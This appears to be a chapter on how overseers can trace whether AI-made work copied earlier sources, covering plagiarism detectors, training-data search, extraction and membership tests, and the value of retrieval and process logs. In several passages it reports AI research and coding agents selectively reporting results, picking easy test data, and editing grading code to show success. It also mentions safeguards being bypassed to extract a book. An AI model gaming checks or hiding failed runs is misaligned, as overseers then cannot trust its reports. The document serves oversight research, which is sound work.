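Tests and proofs can't show whether the AI copied its compression routine, so the overseer has to compare it with other code. The hard part is finding the original, as in Christiano's example of plagiarised art and Taylor and colleagues' example of a disguised novel.

Even a quick comparison takes too long if the overseer has to repeat it for every possible source. At one minute each, checking a novel against a million others would take nearly two years. Software can narrow the search, but its results depend on the kind of resemblance it is designed to detect.

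### Matching the wording

The quickest check looks for exact copies. A program computes a short number, called a *hash*, from each file. Identical files get the same hash, and different files almost never do. The program can look up the artifact's hash in a list of millions of others. This check misses edited and partial copies, because changing one comma changes the hash, and a copied chapter has a different hash from the whole book.

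To find partial copies, a program can hash short overlapping pieces of each text. Keeping all the hashes would take more storage than the texts themselves. Keeping every fiftieth one doesn't work, because adding a single letter at the beginning of a text shifts every later piece by one place, so the program keeps different pieces. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) solved this problem by choosing hashes by their numerical value instead of their position.

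Their example is the line "A do run run run, a do run run". The program first removes the spaces, punctuation and capitals, which leaves the 21 letters adorunrunrunadorunrun. It then takes every run of five letters (adoru, dorun, orunr and so on) and hashes each of the 17 runs. With made-up values, the first 12 hashes are:

77 74 42 17 98 50 17 98 8 88 67 39

The last five runs of letters are the same as the first five, so they have the same hashes.

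Next, the program looks at the first four hashes, then at the second to the fifth, and so on to the end. From each group of four it keeps the smallest, or the rightmost of the smallest if there is a tie. The first group is 77, 74, 42 and 17, so it keeps 17. The smallest hash in the next two groups is that same 17, so they add nothing. The fourth group is 17, 98, 50 and 17, so it keeps the second 17. After all 14 groups, it has kept five hashes: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17. These are the text's *fingerprints*.

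Suppose another text contains only "a do run run". Its hashes are 77, 74, 42, 17 and 98, and the program keeps 17 from both groups of four, so the two texts share a fingerprint. The method always finds a shared stretch of eight letters or more. Eight letters contain four runs of five, whose hashes form a complete group in both texts, and the program keeps the same hash from each. In general, with runs of k letters and groups of w hashes, it finds every shared stretch of at least w + k − 1 letters. It ignores stretches shorter than k, because otherwise any two texts containing the word "the" would match.

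Schleimer and colleagues fingerprinted 500,000 web pages using runs of 50 characters and groups of 100 hashes. They kept about 2% of nearly two billion hashes, and with these settings the method finds every shared stretch of 149 characters. An older method, which kept only the hashes divisible by 50, skipped almost 30,000 characters in a row on the same pages. Schleimer and colleagues also reported that false alarms seemed not to occur in several years of use, mainly on programming assignments.

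Fingerprinting misses copies that someone has reworded in enough places. If a writer changes one word in every line of a novel, very few runs of 50 characters will still match the original. That would be tedious for a person, but an AI can do it to a whole book in minutes.

### Comparing the structure of code

For code, the program can replace every variable name with the same letter before it calculates the hashes, so renaming the variables in the compression routine wouldn't hide the copying. Reordering the functions wouldn't do much to hide it either, because the code inside each function stays the same. Fingerprinting would probably catch this copy if the original project was in the collection.

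JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programs, compares structure more directly. It turns each program into a list of *tokens*, such as "start of a loop" or "call to a function", and calculates what share of them match. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses* (Colombo, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) used JPlag to study how often GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, reproduced code under *copyleft* licences. These licences let people reuse code but restrict how they may license and distribute anything they build from it.

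The researchers took 7,347 Java functions from popular projects that were older than the model. They gave the model each function's heading and the comment describing it, and asked it five times to write the rest. They treated a similarity above 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, as suspicious. For 3.35% of the functions, at least one of the five answers was suspicious. When the researchers also supplied the surrounding code from the original project, the share rose to 19.50%.

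Colombo and colleagues warn that copying may build up, because a developer who accepts one copied function gives the model more of the original project to continue from. But memory may not explain the whole increase, since the surrounding code also shows which data and helper functions the missing function has to use, leaving fewer sensible ways to write it. The researchers partly addressed this by supplying only the short functions that read and set stored values, which reveal little about what the missing function does. Of 631 functions that had looked suspicious with the full surrounding code, 18.7% still looked suspicious under this restriction, compared with 9.2% when the model saw only the heading and comment.

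The model is now old, so the study can't show how often current models do this. It also covers only the easier half of the overseer's task, because the researchers knew which original to compare with each answer. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that attempts the other half, finding the original. It searches the web for code similar to a model's code, compares the results and looks up the licence of each likely source. It doesn't need the model's training data, but it can't find a source that isn't on the web.

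Structural comparison also fails when the copy has a different structure. Sumner's Rust version of Bun is entirely a translation of the Zig version, but a tool that compares tokens within a single language couldn't match the two.

### Finding a paraphrase

To find reworded text, a program can compare meanings. A language model turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If a and b are two such lists, a common measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

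cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 would mean the lists point in the same direction.

PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, ran a plagiarism detection task in 2025. The organisers used language models to paraphrase paragraphs from one scientific paper and insert them into another, then gave contestants both papers and asked them to match the passages. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple comparisons of embeddings reached a recall (the share of copied text they found) of up to 0.8 and a precision (the share of flagged text that was really copied) of up to 0.5. Most of the methods did much worse on PAN's data from 2015. The organisers later conceded, in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), that the 2025 task had been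 unrealistic and relatively easy.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, in which contestants had to find the sources themselves. Language models merged two, three or four papers into a new one, and contestants had to trace 200 of these merged papers to their sources among 100,000 articles.

A standard keyword search, which gives more weight to rare words, placed an average of 58% of a paper's sources among its first ten results. The figure for embeddings was only 45%. Keywords probably worked better because technical terms often survive paraphrasing and each appears in few papers. Even a program that only matched numbers found 17%, since language models rarely change numbers when rewording text. The winning team combined keywords with embeddings and searched for each sentence separately, which placed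 85% of the sources in the first ten results and 96% in the first hundred.

These results probably overstate how well the methods would do against a determined plagiarist, because the organisers had AI models select merged papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. Even so, no method found any source for one of the 200 papers. That paper discussed digital health tools, while its supposed sources included work on turning stories into videos, and the organisers concluded that the model had apparently made it up. They also created 543 papers without this selection, but left them out of the main competition because they weren't sure that every paper still contained enough of its sources to count as plagiarism.

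### Searching for copied ideas

A research proposal can also take another paper's method and describe it in mostly new terms. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for this in 50 AI-written research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on the experts' own topics, produced with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were examples that two earlier studies had published to show what AI systems could do.

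Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts gave a document 5 out of 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step for step, and 4 if it took a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote those papers whether they agreed, and lowered some scores as a result.

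Of the 50 documents, 18 (36%) scored 4 or 5. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of the 50), and Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors for the other six. One of the confirmed documents used "resonance graph" for what the earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and every other part of its method also had a counterpart there. That document was a proposal from a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, in which experts judged AI-written proposals more novel than human ones. Those experts were assessing novelty and feasibility, not looking for sources.

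The 24% is not a reliable estimate for AI-written research in general. The sample was small, the model dates from 2024, and each expert chose three proposals out of five. People told to presume plagiarism may be too ready to find it, and the authors who confirmed the claims had some interest in getting credit. But the experts had limited time, and Gupta and Pruthi think they probably missed some copying.

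To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They then asked two language models to detect the copying under three conditions.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

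GPT-4o may have scored higher with the proposal alone only because it had written the disguised versions. Both models usually recognised the copying when they were given the source, but missed much more of it when they had to find the source themselves. This is the same difficulty as with the plagiarised novel, measured on research papers. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, detected none of the 36 disguised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

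All 480 proposals were copies, so a program that answered "plagiarised" every time would have scored 100%. The percentages show how much copying the models missed, but not how often they would wrongly flag original work as plagiarised.

### What a match is worth

False alarms matter most when copying is rare. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 works, of which 2% are copies, with a detector that flags 90% of copies and 5% of originals. The detector flags 180 of the 200 copies and 490 of the 9,800 originals, so only 180 of its 670 flags, or about 27%, are right. If 24% of the works were copies, the same detector would flag 2,160 copies and 380 originals, and 85% of its flags would be right. An overseer needs to know roughly how common copying is to judge how likely a flag is to be right.

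Flags that are right 27% of the time can still be useful if each one names a source, because someone can then compare 670 pairs of works instead of investigating all 10,000 works. But an overseer who rejected every flagged work without checking it would throw away 490 originals. The detector would also miss 20 copies among the 9,330 works it didn't flag.

After finding a similar work, the overseer still has to explain the resemblance. One function in Colombo and colleagues' study counts how often people in a queue have overtaken each other, and prints "Too chaotic" if anyone has moved too far. GPT-4 Turbo's version printed the same message and had a similarity of 1.0. But the function solves a well-known programming exercise on HackerRank, and that exercise specifies the function's name and the message. Many people have published solutions, so the match doesn't show that the model copied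 this particular project, or that it copied anyone's solution.

Engineers who follow the same design code will draw many similar bridge joints, so shared oddities are better evidence of copying than shared good practice is. If the AI's compression routine and another project's contain the same misspelt comment and the same unused variable, coincidence is hard to believe.

Even when copying is certain, the overseer may not know whether the AI had the right to copy. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that licence-detection tools produce both false positives and false negatives, and that nearly identical code may exist under different licences. If one copy of the compression routine allows commercial use and another forbids it, comparing the code can't show which one the AI used.

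Finding no match is also weak evidence of originality. The AI may have taken a joint design from a competitor's unpublished drawings, which no search of published work would find. It may also have changed what it copied so much that the available methods can't connect it to its source. In these cases, and when a match might be a coincidence, it helps to know what the AI had access to, which access logs or a search of its training data may show.

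Detectors that estimate whether an AI wrote a text don't help with any of this. The overseer already knows that an AI produced the artifact, and a detector that labels both copied and original AI work "AI-written" can't distinguish them. Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple program could distinguish the titles of AI-written proposals from those of human papers with 94% accuracy, which might help a journal editor who suspects that a submission came from an AI. But Greiner-Petter and colleagues point out that signs of AI use don't imply misconduct, because researchers now legitimately use AI to polish their own writing.

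## Tracing what the AI drew on

First Proof gives AI systems research problems in mathematics and sends their answers to expert referees. In its second round, all three referees of one solution asked for revisions because similar arguments were already in the literature and the AI had not cited them. One referee, whose review appears in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), called this a serious oversight if the AI had been aware of the earlier work, and especially if that work had inspired it. The referee had found the earlier work and could compare the arguments, but needed to know what the AI had seen to judge how serious the omission was.

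Knowing a maker's sources can also clear the maker of copying. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies wanted to sell its own version of the start-up software in IBM's personal computers. One group studied IBM's code and wrote down what it did, and a programmer who had never seen that code wrote the new version from the description. Phoenix could then say that any resemblance arose because both programs did the same job. An AI trained on much of the world's public code can't easily use this defence, because if its compression routine resembles another project's, the overseer can't assume that the AI never saw that project.

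### Three routes for earlier work

The other project's routine could have been in the AI's *training data*, the text and code the developer used to build the model. The AI could also have retrieved it during the task, by searching the web or opening a file. Or the user could have supplied it, perhaps when an engineer pasted it into the instructions without noticing the licence. In that case the client shares the blame and has the evidence in its own files.

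A complete record of the task would reveal retrieval and pasting, since both happen during the task. But an AI can also reproduce a routine from its parameters, which were trained months earlier, without making a telltale search. The agent in Christiano's oracle game likewise had no need to search, because it had memorised its cheats. To investigate whether a routine came from training, the overseer needs the training data or some way of testing the model itself.

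### Searching the training data

The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Its tool OLMoTrace takes a few seconds to compare a model's answer with about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of that data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues described the tool in a 2025 paper of the same name.

OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of an AI's answer that occur word for word in its training data, keeps those made of the rarest words, and shows the documents that contain them. It is fast because it uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can look up a phrase in this index as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the word, and repeating with the rest. With 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42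 steps.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other pages. The tool also misses paraphrases, so it would not find Taylor and colleagues' disguised novel. Unlike a web search, though, it covers pages that have since disappeared.

Most commercial developers keep their training data private, so only they can run such a search. A developer could run it for an overseer and return only the matching passages, without publishing anything. The overseer would then have to trust that the search covered all the data.

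### Making the model repeat a text

An overseer who suspects that a model drew on a particular source can run an *extraction* test, which means giving the model the beginning of the source and checking whether it continues word for word. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues did this in 2025 with models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time.

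A model is very unlikely to do this by luck. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 50% chance requires an average of about 98.6% per token. With only an even chance of guessing each token, the model would produce the passage less than once in a thousand trillion attempts. Memorisation varies greatly between books. The same model had memorised only about 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

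In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, in long, nearly exact passages. They recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after bypassing its safeguards by trying many variations of the request. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4.0%.

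GPT-4.1's 4.0% could mean that it remembered little of the book or that its safeguards worked well. A successful extraction is therefore strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. The overseer must also already have the suspected source to run the test. Success shows only that the model could have copied the source, so the overseer still has to compare the source with the artifact.

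### Guessing whether a document was in the training data

*Membership inference* is a way to look for subtler traces. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, so a tester can check whether the model assigns a document a higher probability than it assigns similar documents. It is hard to know what probability the model would have assigned if it had never seen the document. A dull contract may be easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it, while an original poem may remain hard to predict after training.

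In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several of these methods on models with public training data. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. Large models usually see each document only a few times among billions of others, so one document leaves little trace. Some earlier successes came from comparing older training texts with newer texts from outside the training data, which a detector can tell apart by date. Hayes and colleagues did better in 2025 by training many comparison models with and without particular documents. But in realistic settings, a randomly chosen training document scored higher than a randomly chosen outside document less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

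The owner of a document can prepare a better test before publishing the document. Suppose a software firm puts a random 12-digit number in a comment in its code and keeps 999 others secret. A model that wasn't trained on the code would have a one in a thousand chance of assigning the published number a higher probability than all the secret ones. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommended tests of this kind in 2024 because the tester can calculate the rate of false alarms. The firm needs access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services often hide, and the test doesn't work for code already published without such a number.

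### Estimating what a document contributed

Even if the other project's routine was in the training data, the AI might have written the same code without it. *Training-data attribution* methods are meant to estimate how much a document contributed to an output. The obvious experiment is to retrain the model without the document and see whether the output becomes less probable, but one training run can cost many millions of dollars.

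A cheaper approximation uses *influence functions*. Let g(z) be the direction in which a training document z pushes the model's parameters, and g(y) the direction that would make the output y more probable. The estimated influence of z on y is

g(y) · H⁻¹ g(z)

where H is a table of numbers that describes how strongly the rest of the training resists a change in each direction. Ignoring H, suppose a model has two parameters and the output favours the direction (2, −1). A document that pushes in the direction (3, 1) has an influence of 6 − 1 = 5, so it makes the output more probable. Another that pushes in the direction (1, 4) has an influence of 2 − 4 = −2 and makes it less probable.

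Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence on a typical output was spread over many documents. In the larger models, the most influential documents often shared a theme with the output but few words. This makes the method less useful to an overseer who wants to know whether one project deserves credit. In 2024, Chang and colleagues found that the documents with the most influence on a model's statement of a fact often did not state that fact themselves.

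| Method | What it can show | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | That matching wording was there | The developer, unless the data are public |
| Extraction | That the model memorised a text | Usually nobody, if the overseer can use the model |
| Membership inference | That a text was probably there, with a high error rate | The developer, if the service hides probabilities |
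| Attribution | Roughly how much a document influenced an output | The developer, unless the data and parameters are public |
| Retrieval logs | What the AI opened during the task | Whoever runs the AI, and sometimes a search provider |

### What a retrieval log adds

An AI agent works through a program that passes its requests to search engines, files and other tools. That program can record each request, when it was made and the text that came back. The times matter because the AI may have written its own compression routine before it opened the other project's routine to check for similar work.

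The log has to cover every copy of the AI that worked on the task, since one copy can read a source and pass a summary to another. It should also store the retrieved text, because a web page may change after the AI reads it. Some services run the search on their own computers and give the client only a list of links, without the text. An overseer who runs the agent can collect most of this information without the developer's help. But even a complete log with no relevant source rules out only retrieval, and the AI could still have drawn on a source in some other way.

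### Solutions that mathematicians had already published

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. He had marked the problems "open" because he did not know of any solution. Weil deleted the post.

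OpenAI's later paper, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), correctly describes the ten results as previously published solutions that GPT-5 had found. It explains that Erdős's problems and their solutions are scattered across many sources, so mathematicians sometimes work on a problem that someone solved decades ago. Finding the papers was useful, but the announcement was wrong about where the solutions came from. Someone who checked the papers GPT-5 had found could have corrected the announcement before publication.

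A proof that an AI writes itself is harder to judge when someone later finds a similar published one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries in a public list of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to 30 June 2026. Of the results with little human involvement, about 60 had no known comparable literature, and about 25 had comparable literature that people identified only afterwards. So about three in ten results that might have looked new at first had a published counterpart, and that share of these results can only rise as people find more papers. The survey also describes an AI screening of 700 problems marked "open". Human experts judged that the AI had addressed 13 of them, but eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature.

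Volunteers do much of the searching for earlier solutions. After an AI solved Erdős problem 728, a forum participant called KoishiChan looked for an earlier solution and found none. KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to other problems that AI was claimed to have solved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that an earlier solution may still exist, since nobody can prove that it doesn't.

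AI may produce results faster than people can search by hand for their sources. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released proofs that it said fully or partly solved hundreds of open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checkable proof, but only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. A computer-checked proof can't show whether the model followed someone's earlier argument.

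### The enzyme that a Copenhagen group had already studied

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Its researchers had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude examined over 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20.

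One copy of the agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats lay beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and a protein of unknown function. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic named the system ART. Scientists already knew of the reverse transcriptase, so Anthropic claimed only the repeats and the partner gene as new. The work had not been peer reviewed, and the researchers did not know what the system does.

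Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of that article, reports that Mestre said he had found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. It also reports that, over three years of working with Claude, he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

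Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The company's consumer terms have allowed training on chats since 2025 if the user permits it, so outsiders can't confirm the statement about training from the published policy alone.

Mestre did not claim to have proof. In elDiarioAR's interview *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he said Anthropic might have used his data, but he thought it more likely that its scientists already knew about the sequences and guided Claude towards them with prepared data. In October, NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* repeated Anthropic's denial and found no established evidence that the company had used his work. On 16 October, in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif"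 iddiası* (2026), Mestre added that Claude could read his project files on Google Drive and his team's Slack messages. He still could not say whether Claude had used them, but he again questioned the description of the result as an autonomous discovery.

He also stressed that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses. This is weak evidence of copying, because the genes exist in nature and their sequences were in public databases. A mistake from Mestre's draft that reappeared in Anthropic's paper would be stronger evidence. The two groups named the systems differently; Mestre's called them "jumbotrons".

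According to The Insider, both groups also analysed data from the same 2022 experiment. How much this overlap matters depends on how many suitable datasets were public. If there was only one, any competent researcher would have used it. If there were 20 equally good ones, an independent choice would have matched only one time in 20.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude made the discovery independently. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, cite transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. They attribute this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. A model that notices repeats in general wouldn't need Mestre's drafts to notice these. But the transcripts can't rule out that something in the model's training made it more interested in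 this family of enzymes.

To settle the question, someone whom both sides trust would need to examine all three routes. They could check the training data of Mythos 5 for "jumbotrons" and for sentences from Mestre's drafts. Because the drafts were unpublished, a match would be serious evidence that his material had reached the model, though they would still have to find out whether it had affected the search. Mestre could also try an extraction test himself, by giving the model the first half of a distinctive sentence and checking whether it produces the rest. A correct completion would be hard to explain unless his drafts had reached the model, though a failed test would prove little.

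To check for retrieval, the examiner would need all the agents' complete logs up to the moment when one of them noticed the repeats. The permission Mestre gave to his own sessions should not have extended to Anthropic's agents, and the logs could confirm that it didn't. Mestre's second explanation concerns material supplied by people, so the examiner would also need the full instructions, the prepared dataset and an account of how Anthropic's scientists chose it. If one of the scientists had heard about jumbotrons at a conference, that might not be in any computer log.

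### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. In the official template, developers name the large public datasets they used, list the top 10% of the web domains they collected data from, ranked by amount of content, and state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a high-level description of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system, including whether they contain copyrighted material.

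Neither law requires a list of individual works. A summary might show that the developer collected code from GitHub, which hosts the project with the restrictive licence along with millions of others. The AI could therefore have been trained on the compression routine, but most overseers would have assumed that was possible anyway. Similarly, if a developer disclosed that it had trained on some users' chats, Mestre still wouldn't know whether his drafts were among them.

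Courts can demand more detail from companies in lawsuits. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's experts search training data under controlled conditions, and a judge later ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A 2025 settlement between authors and Anthropic produced a list of roughly 480,000 books that authors could search. The list covered pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded, not necessarily the books it used for training.

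These disclosures help the parties to a lawsuit, often years after the event and under confidentiality orders. An overseer who has to accept or reject a codebase this week can't wait that long. The overseer could instead make the purchase conditional on the AI's developer searching its training data for long matches with the delivered code, and on whoever ran the AI handing over the retrieval logs.

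## Keeping and reading a record of how the work was made

An overseer who collects an AI's retrieval logs can also collect the rest of the record of its work, including failed attempts and any reasoning it wrote down. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much this helps in auditing AI scientist systems, which plan experiments, run them and write a paper. An automated auditor that read only the papers was right 51% of the time about whether they had a particular flaw, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

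### What the papers left out

Luo and colleagues studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each system had to develop a program that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as that the fourth shape must be red. The researchers then looked for four pitfalls.

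An AI research system can make a method look good by choosing favorable test datasets. Given a list of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory usually took the first four, whatever they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets 18% of the time when it was given no earlier results, but 47% of the time when it was given the best previous score on each dataset.

Data leakage occurs when a method trains on the data meant for testing it. To detect this, the researchers secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that hadn't trained on the test data could hardly score above 80% or 70% on it. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had often used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

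Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure of success makes the results look best. The researchers found no sign that either system did this on purpose, but the order in which the instructions listed two measures affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported.

The last pitfall is selective reporting, or running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test score. The researchers gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%.

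For the audit, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each pitfall, half of which contained it. When a pitfall was rare, they inserted it by hand, for example by adding the test data to the training data and editing the logs to match. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. In this table, the figure before each arrow is for the paper alone, and the figure after is for the paper with logs and code.

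| Pitfall | Correct verdicts | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient test datasets | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of flaws it caught with the share of its flags that were right, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

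With the paper alone, the auditor flagged flawed and sound projects at almost the same rate, so a flag was very weak evidence of a flaw. With the record, the auditor was about 2.6 times as likely to flag a flawed project as a sound one. If one project in ten has a flaw, only about 22% of those flags would be right. An overseer should therefore investigate a flagged project before rejecting it, as with plagiarism detectors.

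Part of the improvement may come from the code rather than the process record. Luo and colleagues added the logs and the code together, and an overseer judging a codebase already has the code. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, which is often visible in the code. The logs were also accurate, because the researchers had made them match the flaws they inserted. If an AI could edit its own logs, they might be much less useful to the auditor.

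### Runs that the AI threw away

The record matters most for selective reporting, because the finished work can look the same whether or not results were left out. Suppose a method does nothing, but each experiment has a 5% chance of making it look successful. In 20 independent experiments, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reported only a successful experiment would contain the same code and numbers as a paper by someone who ran one experiment and got lucky, so a reader has to know about the other 19 to tell them apart.

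Engineering work has the same problem. If a defect makes a test fail half the time, an AI that runs the test up to five times has a 97% chance of getting a pass it can show the overseer. An AI designing a footbridge could simulate it with ten assumptions about damping and hand over only the simulation in which the deck stays still. The overseer could repeat that simulation and get the same answer. The nine failures would be evidence about the bridge itself, but the overseer would need the record to see them.

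An overseer who has the record can still miss what is in it. Even with the logs, the auditor missed a third of the selective reporting.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of what people have found in the logs of AI agents. Some agents that seemed to have fixed a bug had found the fix in the project's later history. Others had changed the code that graded them so that it reported success. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes AgentLens, a tool that scores the steps an agent took in order to identify solutions that passed the tests despite a flawed process.

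Logs can also reveal the overseer's own mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test where AI agents handle an airline's customers. After they removed those tasks, the agents' average score for solving a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent program that came with examples from the test used to evaluate it. The researchers discovered this from their logs after they had finished the evaluation.

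One objection is that only the result matters, so an unexpected shortcut is a sign of ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work there. The objection is more persuasive when the overseer wants one particular artifact, since a fix copied from the project's own history still fixes the bug. But it doesn't apply to the footbridge, where the discarded simulations are a reason to doubt the design.

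### Rewarding the steps

A pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct. A teacher who marks only answers will reward this method, and the pupil will then get 15/65 wrong by cancelling the fives. In AI training, marking only the answer is called *outcome supervision* and marking each step is called *process supervision*.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school arithmetic. A model trained on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, and a model trained to imitate human solutions step by step got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. These last two figures are rough because the people who marked the steps often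 disagreed.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to harder problems and used them to train a scoring model. The model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. When it chose from 100 solutions to each question from recent maths and science exams, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scoring model trained only on final answers. The two models were trained on different data, but a smaller experiment with identical data also favoured step labels.

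Steps are harder to score correctly outside mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent may fail because it left something out, so there may be no wrong step to mark. For example, an AI that never checks which type of weld it is dealing with can fail even if each line of its calculation is correct. Developers also usually need a trained model to score steps at scale, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and that an AI in training may learn to exploit them.

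*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for checking work before it is finished. If a process has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, 99 will be right on average, but all 100 will be right only 37% of the time. It may also be hard to tell from the final result which step went wrong, because later steps blur the effects of earlier ones.

In Emadi's example, a factory makes chips in 50 stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers. If 85% of the evidence about a stage survives each later stage, the tests can reveal a fault up to about 47 stages back, so the factory needs at least one earlier inspection. If 90% survives, the limit is 72 stages and final testing is enough. The limit is the number of later stages h at which n × Δ² × ηʰ falls to about 1, where n is the number of wafers, Δ² is the strength of the effect (0.2 here) and η is the share of evidence that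 survives each stage.

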